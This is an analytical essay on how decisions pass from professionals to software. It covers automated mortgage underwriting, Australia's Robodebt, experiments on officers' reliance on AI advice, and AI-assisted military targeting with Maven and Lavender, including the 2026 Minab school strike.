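In 1993 the lender Countrywide introduced software that copied the decisions of its expert underwriters. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, instead based its scores on which past borrowers had defaulted. It then tested its scoring method against human underwriters. John Straka recounted in 2000 that scoring a sample of 700 loans took a few hours, while underwriters spent six months reviewing the full set of about 1,000. Both methods approved roughly half. Over the next three years, the loans rejected by the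 scoring method went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those it had approved. The loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as the ones they had approved.

In 1995 Freddie Mac released its automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025) finds that less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. The share rose sharply in 1998 and levelled off at just over 60 per cent in 2001. Software, including lenders' own systems, handled about two-thirds of all home mortgages by 2002, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). In 2023 the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac systems alone handled about two-thirds.

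Cost caused most of the early delay. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, the software did not connect to lenders' other systems, and neither company accepted the other's approvals. In 1998 a wave of homeowners refinanced their mortgages, and many lenders used the software instead of rushing to hire underwriters as they had in earlier waves. Lenders could see the benefit at once, much as American commanders could with the Predator.

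Loan officers had little power to stop automated underwriting. The lending decision belonged to their employer, no licensing body reserved it for them, and within a few years lenders could tell from defaults whether the software predicted them better than the officers did. Loans the software approved were also easier to sell, and selling them shifted much of the risk away from the lender. Underwriters still decided the applications that Loan Prospector marked "caution".

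The software changed the lending rules as well as who applied them. Manual guidelines usually limited a borrower's debt payments to 36 per cent of income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted 72 per cent if the borrower was strong in other ways. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the first lenders to use it closed loans only about four days sooner, but lent more relative to borrowers' income and pushed up local house prices. House prices in different places also began to move more closely together, because many lenders relied on the same rules. Armies that share targeting software could likewise make the same mistake at once, whereas separate staffs would have made different ones.

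### Robodebt

Staff at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year in which a person's tax records did not match the income they had reported while on benefits. An officer could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed money. In 2015 the government began a scheme that became known as Robodebt, and by late 2016 an automated system was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

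The system took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone is unemployed for half the year and correctly reports no income, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the agency would demand money back unless the person could prove they hadn't earned it.

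Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the debts were wrong. Tribunal members began cancelling debts the same year. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the agency kept using it. The agency stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

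Michigan and the Netherlands had failures similar to Robodebt. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that claimants had committed fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk score to choose which parents' childcare benefits to check. Officials reviewed those cases but got no explanation of the scores, and the authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

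### No longer asking the professional

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this kind of change in a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. A street-level bureaucrat is an official who deals with people directly and has some freedom in applying the rules, such as a caseworker or police officer. In a screen-level agency the official still handles each case, but a computer guides and limits the decision. In a system-level agency the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and staff design it, maintain it or answer questions from the public. Two of their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In the traffic system, a camera photographs a speeding car and a computer sends the fine.

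In a system-level agency, the freedom to interpret the rules passes to the people who turn the law into software. In Robodebt, the choice to average income settled hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

Professionals who still handle each case have to be persuaded in every one. Utah's judges saw thousands of recommendations and could reject any of them. Whoever controls the work can redesign the process with one decision, and after that nobody needs the professional's agreement. This is why welfare automation could spread within months while doctors and judges were still arguing about advice. The redesign also removes the person most likely to notice a mistake. A caseworker who phoned an employer would have seen that averaging income gave the wrong answer.

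Bypassing professionals works well enough when the rule is complete and the data match it. A speed camera, for example, measures what the law prohibits. The data did not match the rule in Robodebt, which used annual income data to enforce a rule about fortnightly income.

Professionals are harder to bypass where the law requires their judgment. American constitutional law requires a judicial officer to review an arrest made without a warrant, so a court cannot remove the judge entirely. But other people can make some of the judge's other decisions. Kentucky, for example, lets court staff release some low-risk people accused of minor offences without asking a judge about bail. Similarly, in medicine, radiologists never see the images that ChestLink reports on.

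| Decision | Can anyone measure mistakes? | Who is blamed for them | Who controls the work | Who gains from speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Partly, mostly by asking other radiologists | The doctor who signs | A licensed profession | Hospitals with too few radiologists | Advice, with a narrow exception for normal images |
| Bail | Only for defendants who are released | The judge, often in public | Courts, within constitutional limits | Few, since hearings already take minutes | Advice that judges often reject |
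| Mortgages | Yes, within a few years | Lenders and the companies that buy their loans | The employer | Lenders, especially in a boom | Software settles most cases |
| Welfare debts | Only if people appeal | At first, the person who received the letter | The agency | The agency's budget | Bypassed caseworkers, then reversed |

In this table, accuracy affects who makes the decision less than Meehl would have hoped. Bail scores ranked defendants more accurately than most judges did, but judges kept the decision. Robodebt was less accurate than the caseworkers it replaced. Control of the work explains both results better than accuracy does, and measurement helps explain why lenders' automation lasted and Robodebt did not.

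| Case | First convincing demonstration | Formal authorisation | Routine reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (ChestLink) | 2023, in the study of 1,529 patients | 2022, in the European Union | None by late 2026 |
| Bail scores, mid-Atlantic city | No clear date | Mid-2000s, as advice only | None as a replacement for judges |
| Mortgages | 1994, in Freddie Mac's pilot with lenders | 1995 | 1998 to 2001 |
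| Robodebt | None | 2015 | 2016, withdrawn in 2019 |

### What armies have in common with them

Armies resemble all four of these groups. Officers train and promote their own successors, as doctors do, and commanders answer personally for decisions that can kill people or take away their freedom, as judges do. But an army is also a hierarchy, so its leaders can reorganise the work by order, as those of a welfare agency or a bank can. An army gains more from speed than any of the four, because a slow decision can get its own soldiers killed.

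The main thing armies lack is feedback. A lender makes thousands of similar loans a year and learns which ones fail. Most armies fight rarely, and against a different enemy each time. Even in war they face the same problem as the bail researchers, because nobody can observe what a person killed in a strike would have done if left alone. The force that ordered the strike often also decides whether the target was legitimate. Ukraine's drone units do get daily feedback, but mostly on whether a drone hit its target and much less on whether the target was the right one. Air defence is the biggest exception, because a crew soon knows whether it stopped a missile.

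Armies also lack much of the outside review that eventually ended Robodebt. Australians could challenge their debts at a tribunal and then in court, and stopping the scheme still took more than three years. People cannot appeal before they are attacked, and their families can seldom appeal afterwards. An army that automated a bad rule could therefore keep using it for longer than a welfare agency would.

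The staff who prepare a commander's decisions are the easiest to bypass. An intelligence analyst who chooses which possible targets to pass on is much like a loan officer, since a superior can give the task to software without changing the law or consulting the analyst's profession. The commander who approves the strike is closer to a judge. Software may therefore choose what reaches the commander long before any rule lets it approve a strike. The commander would still formally decide, but only among the options the software had selected.

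## Experiments on how officers and cadets use machine advice

An officer reviewing software's recommendations can err by following bad advice (automation bias) or refusing good advice (algorithm aversion). Warnings about military AI mostly assume that officers will follow advice too readily, while the idea that the profession resists AI implies that they will refuse it too often. Researchers have tested for both errors in cadets, serving officers and members of the public.

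### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments, surveyed 9,000 adult civilians in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They practised five times, with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some of the features obscured.

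After each answer, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could change or keep their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. Besides these eight versions, there was a ninth in which participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

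Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by an index of what they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers in an estimated 20 per cent of the rounds in which an AI advised them. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a middling background and dropped to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding of a subject. On their reading, people who have never dealt with AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

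The curve shows how much people relied on AI, but not whether they were right to. Half of the advice was correct, so switching was often right. The people with the strongest background in AI switched even less than those with none, so on this measure alone they could be the most averse to its advice. Better evidence that they used advice well comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 as their background in AI increased. The top of the curve is also based on few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

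People who were good at the task relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time. Describing the AI as well tested made people more willing to follow it, but mainly those who already trusted AI more than average. If officers are similar, good test results will first persuade those who are already open to AI and may have little effect on those most opposed.

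### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched answers, in the paper's summary tables | 14% | 23% |
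| Switched answers, in the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper calculates switching rates in two ways without explaining the difference, and the two kinds of rate cannot be compared with each other. By either calculation, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did.

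The two rows on automation bias also have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have shown automation bias. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, so they better measure how often people follow bad advice. On both measures, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's.

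The figures for aversion mostly reflect how Kahn and colleagues counted, so they provide very little evidence about whether cadets resist machines. The researchers recorded aversion whenever the AI was right and the person did not switch, which appears to include people who already had the right answer. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of them, or 258. If the cadets did as well as they had during practice, their first answer was already right in 77 per cent of those 258 rounds, which leaves about 59 in which correct advice contradicted them. Yet the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

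A more useful finding is that the cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, by the rates in the paper's text) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). They switched at almost the same rate for an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) as for a human one (6.1 per cent). Neither factor had a significant effect on the public sample. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. It would be in ordinary life, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were trusting an official assurance, which is only as reliable as the testing behind it.

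Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of it. But the study did not train anyone and then measure the effect, so the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is too strong. The two groups also differed in nationality, West Point selects its students, and the surveys were three years apart. When the researchers adjusted for background in AI, practice scores, age and sex, being a cadet still predicted less bias, but background in AI did not. This counts against an explanation based on knowledge, although the adjustment tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

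Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon before returning to academic work, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets are also more than twenty years away from senior rank.

### When the question is whether to strike

Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross's *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to a real decision than asking cadets to identify drawings of aeroplanes, where a mistake kills nobody. They recreated the interface of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral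 damage (harm to civilians and their property).

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information and that the team found no automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study. He also criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating, without evidence, that officers will automatically approve whatever a machine recommends.

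The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion. Strictly, that term means rejecting correct advice, and an officer who wants more proof from a machine before approving a strike near civilians may just be careful. Either way, these participants do not seem to be protecting their own role. Most of their reluctance seems to have come from not seeing the machine's reasons, and a person who objected to machines on principle would still object after seeing them.

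Extra detail takes time to read, however. If a force adds explanations to win its officers' trust and then raises the number of targets per hour, the officers may trust the advice without scrutinizing it.

Other evidence suggests that people trust machine advice too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. But they changed their answer less often when the robot disagreed that a target was a civilian than when it disagreed that a target was an enemy.

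That asymmetry may partly reconcile the two studies. People seem to be harder to persuade to attack than to hold back, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant where an attack would do the most harm. If so, officers will probably accept software that advises them to hold fire before they accept software that advises them to shoot. Neither study tested this prediction directly.

### What senior officers want from a machine

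Cadets and junior personnel do not decide what a force adopts. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers, most of them between 36 and 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. He reports in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* that the October 2023 survey got nearly 100 good responses and that the sample does not represent the US military.

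Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary products whose features vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy, and rated each description on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's precision and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied independently, averaging over all the ratings shows how much each feature raises or lowers trust. The table converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

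| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

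One step on the original five-point rating equals 0.25 here. On average, full autonomy lowered these officers' trust by about a third of a step, much less than the highest civilian casualties, which lowered it by more than a whole step. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, slightly above the neutral point of 0.5. Systems that shared control with a human averaged 0.68, and officers trusted them more than manually operated ones. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust further.

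In their comments, some officers took firmer positions than the averages show. One wanted precision above 95 per cent in strike systems with no human to hold accountable, a condition that a system could be shown to meet in testing. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI was a big part of the future. Better technology is unlikely to end objections like this one, which resembles Ramos's.

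Telling officers that China or Russia had adopted the same technology did not significantly change their trust in it. This suggests that competition with China will speed up delegation mainly through orders from above, rather than by raising officers' trust. The finding does not refute Posen's theory, which depends on alarm among politicians, not officers.

The officers rated a technology used on the battlefield, whether on the ground, in the air or in space, and Lushenko's earlier article describes the survey that way. He later presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but they are weak evidence about how a general would treat a machine's advice on whether to go to war.

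In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. If this is because they grew up with digital technology, delegation may speed up as their generation takes command. But if it is because they are inexperienced, they may become as sceptical as the senior officers after a few years of working with military software.

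### Who already lets someone else drive

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys of 1,000 American adults each, conducted in 2018 and 2020, before chatbots made AI familiar. Respondents rated their support for handing tasks to machines from 1 to 4, with 2.5 as the midpoint. Between the two surveys, support fell from 2.48 to 2.37 for autonomous surgery and from 2.20 to 2.03 for autonomous weapons, while support for autonomous cars was roughly stable, at 2.35 and then 2.41. Weapons had the least support both times, but in 2020 support for them was higher, at 2.31, when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security.

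The surveys also tested whether people who already leave a task to another person find it easier to leave it to a machine. Support for autonomous cars was 42 per cent among people who had never used a ride-sharing app and 63 per cent among those who used one a few times a year. Ride-sharing still predicted support after the researchers adjusted for age, education and familiarity with AI, though people who try new apps may just like new technology.

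Surgery did not fit the pattern. Support for autonomous surgery was no higher than for autonomous cars, even though almost everybody leaves operations to a surgeon. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that choosing to hand over a daily task is different from having to hand over a rare and frightening one.

In a headquarters, the commander is more like the passenger, who already depends on someone else, and may not mind much if software takes over sorting the evidence. The intelligence analyst is more like the driver and would be giving up a task. This analogy comes from civilian attitudes to cars, but it fits the naval pilots who kept landing by hand for decades when a machine could have done it.

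### From individual reliance to an army's rules

These experiments give limited support to the idea that the military profession resists AI. The cadets took advice from an AI as readily as from a human. The war college officers objected to particular features more than to AI itself, and the Israeli personnel stopped preferring human sources once they had enough detail. Most of the reluctance was doubt about reliability or concern about harm, which better systems and evidence can reduce.

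None of the experiments put anyone's career at stake. A cadet who accepts advice in a 12-minute survey gives up no rank or authority. An officer might follow software advice in an experiment and still oppose a reorganisation that abolished the officer's post. Conversely, officers may support buying a system they would not trust in combat.

The experiments may also understate automation bias in daily use. In the aircraft task, participants gave their own answer before they saw the adviser's. An officer at level 2 usually sees the machine's recommendation first and may never form an independent view. The adviser in the task was wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crews who learned to trust their system after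 1991 are a military example. The task also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

The cadets' 8.3 per cent is therefore useful for comparing groups or ways of presenting advice, not for estimating the share of bad targets that real officers would approve. A headquarters could run a similar test on its own staff by slipping known errors into the software's recommendations and counting how many the staff approved. Repeating the test every few months would show whether approval was turning into delegation in practice.

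People such as ministers, lawyers and the generals who write procedures decide whether to delegate formally, and the experiments did not study them in that role. A force can order its staff to follow software they distrust, or forbid them to rely on software they like. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual operator was biased. These results should therefore change a forecast of the date of formal authorisation only slightly. They are more relevant to forecasting whether officers will then use what the rules allow.

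Researchers could test professional resistance directly by giving officers the same accurate system and varying only what they stood to lose. They would tell half the officers that the system would help them make decisions, and the other half that it would make the decisions for them and they would lose their posts. If both groups judged the system equally reliable but the second opposed it much more, the difference in opposition would measure the resistance that these experiments leave out.

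## AI in military decisions since 2023

Two recent wars give some evidence of what officers do under wartime pressure, which experiments cannot show. Israel in Gaza from October 2023 and the United States in Iran from February 2026 both used software that proposed targets much faster than their staffs had. Officially, people still decided what to strike, but there is dispute over how much their approval meant.

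### What AI settles at each level

| Level | Examples in late 2026 | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises | Chatbots on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site | Everything, though often from a machine's draft |
| 2. Recommends, and a person approves | The Maven Smart System, which proposes targets and ways to strike them | Whether to strike each target |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Patriot and some ships' defences in automatic mode | When to use the mode, and whether to stop an engagement |
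| 4. Acts alone | Some Russian drones, if they can choose targets as reported | Where and when to launch |

Most of the AI that armed forces have adopted since 2023 is at levels 1 and 2. The main change has been within level 2, where software now does more of the work before a person gives approval. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used image-recognition software to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that people constantly checked the results. In an exercise the year before, software that suggested the order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than people. Two years later the command was using software to rank targets and suggest weapons in a major war.

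### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Its Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, is now used in most of the steps leading to a strike.

Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data. When recognition software marks a shape in an image as a possible launcher, the system places it on a shared map of friendly and enemy forces (a "common operating picture" in military terms) and adds it to a ranked list of proposed targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and rank targets in Iran.

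Maven next identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these steps in a talk covered in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officers do all this by clicking and dragging in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. A person with the authority to order the strike then approves or rejects the plan.

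By the time a plan reaches its single, final approval, it contains four judgments: that the object is a launcher, that it should come before other targets, that this unit should attack it, and that this munition suits it. If each were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right in only about 81 per cent of plans (0.95⁴). Whoever approves the plan therefore has to catch errors from every earlier step.

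Officers also have reason to check Maven's output, because it has been less accurate than human analysts. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The current system may be much better, but the figures cover only object recognition, and correctly identifying a building does not establish who uses it.

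### How long a reviewer has

Before AI, American staffs reportedly processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Maven raised this to 1,000, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2026 book, *Project Maven*, for a later figure of 5,000 in one day. These figures measure how many targets the staff and software can handle, not how many are struck.

The United States struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Stanley told a conference Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the programme, gives 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

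To illustrate how such rates affect human review, suppose 20 reviewers each spend a full 12-hour shift every day only on reviews. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day. The last column assumes that a proper check takes ten minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each target | Share the staff can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | All |
| 342, the average in Iran | 42 | All |
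| 1,000 | 14 | All |
| 5,000 | Under 3 | 29% |

A staff of 20 reviewers is plausible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army headquarters using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. But the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so we cannot conclude from the table that reviewers there were short of time. At 5,000 targets a day, the staff would need 70 reviewers to give each target ten minutes. If two people had to check every target, a staff of 20 would fall behind even at 1,000 a day.

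The calculation also assumes that review starts when the software proposes a target. Many targets on the first day of a war are fixed sites that analysts may have studied for years. That gives people more time to check them, but the information is also more likely to be out of date.

A staff that works faster still has to find targets worth striking. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Rosen found the same difficulty in the American bombing of Germany.

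### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources differ on the death toll. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Iran says at least 168 people died. A separate UN communication in July cited the same number without calling it final. An early report by Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more.

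The role of AI is also in dispute. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, according to an EconoTimes summary, that military records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and that Maven listed it among its recommended targets. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

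Semafor's sources blame people instead. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated record, and did not compare new images with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a third account, from the Los Angeles Times, in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not share information.

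Despite their different headlines, all of these accounts report that the underlying information was out of date, and none describes software that ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not part of the investigation, also believes that a person made the final decision. If Maven and the reviewers relied on the same old record, their agreement was not independent confirmation. Similarly, the snipers and machine-gunners in Ramos's platoon had all agreed on the wrong location.

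Whether this amounted to delegation depends on what the reviewers did. If someone studied recent images for half an hour and still saw a military site, the fault lay in human judgment and poor records. If people approved the site within minutes because Maven had listed it, they had in practice handed over the decision. Bloomberg's sources suggest the second, but the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing how long the review took and what the reviewers looked at. Its investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the findings by late November.

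Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current procedures can produce such errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the first American experiments with AI targeting, in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when AI arrived, according to the article's headline, but the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the increase does not show that AI was the cause.

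### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel produced targets at high speed before the United States did. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said they used to identify 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. The military's system for this work, called the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Another system, Lavender, helps identify people who may belong to armed groups.

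In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the Israeli army's AI system Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

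If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked wrongly. One officer would need about 206 hours to spend 20 seconds on each name and nearly 6,200 hours to spend ten minutes on each, but the shorter checks saved time by skipping work that might have found the errors.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was legitimate. That description would put Lavender at level 1, whereas the officers' account would put it formally at level 2, with the identification of targets effectively delegated to it.

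Both accounts could be accurate for different units or different weeks. Analysts may not always have followed the rule that they verify each target, and six anonymous officers cannot show how common the 20-second check was. In Shereshevsky and colleagues' experiment, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on information from a machine than from a human. This seems to contradict the officers, but the participants had no commander pressing them for more targets.

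### China's virtual commander

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its use of AI comes mostly from research papers, exercises and purchases. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a military college in Shijiazhuang had built a virtual commander, modelled on experienced officers, to direct large simulated campaigns. They built it partly because senior commanders were seldom available for the simulations, and it was used only in the laboratory.

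Chinese researchers are also testing language models for military planning. In 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human planners would need 48 hours. This is weak evidence of delegation because it does not show that the assessments were good or that any commander would act on them.

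Chinese officers reportedly distrust both their subordinates and machines. Since the mid-2010s the military press has complained about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A general who believes this about junior officers has a reason to let software at headquarters make more of their decisions. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study for CSET, found many Chinese defence experts who doubted that AI was reliable enough for war. The Communist Party also insists on controlling the armed forces itself.

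Silver and colleagues expected centralised hierarchies to keep AI in an advisory role. China's generals may well limit AI to advice on their own decisions while using it to take decisions away from lower ranks. If so, delegation to AI would start with the officers least able to resist it.

### Orders from Washington

The American push for military AI since 2025 has come largely from civilians. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set in law. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered leaders to make Maven a formal programme with long-term funding by the end of September.

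GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff commercial AI models, gained 1.5 million users in its first six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). That is about half of the three million people the Pentagon employs or contracts. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

Oversight did not keep up with the Pentagon's AI ambitions. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue, as Steckler does, that rushed testing will eventually slow adoption.

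Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that the Pentagon's staff officers do essentially the same job as in 1996 or 1956, making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. Canter, who has been one of them, thinks that software could already do much of this, but there is no agreement on which stages to automate. If one office automates its work and the next does not, their speeds differ too much for them to work together properly.

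Canter's account is consistent with the figure of 1.5 million users. An officer can write the same paper faster with a chatbot and then send it through the same offices for the same approvals. Rosen would call this a reform, and it does not change who makes the decisions.

Maven spread differently because a war created demand for it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference that the number of users rose past 100,000 after the Iran war began, and that every command wanted it. The Predator had spread in much the same way, and in both cases an officer still approved the attack. The January strategy probably helped, but Maven was in use long before it, so the case only modestly supports Posen's theory of civilian pressure.

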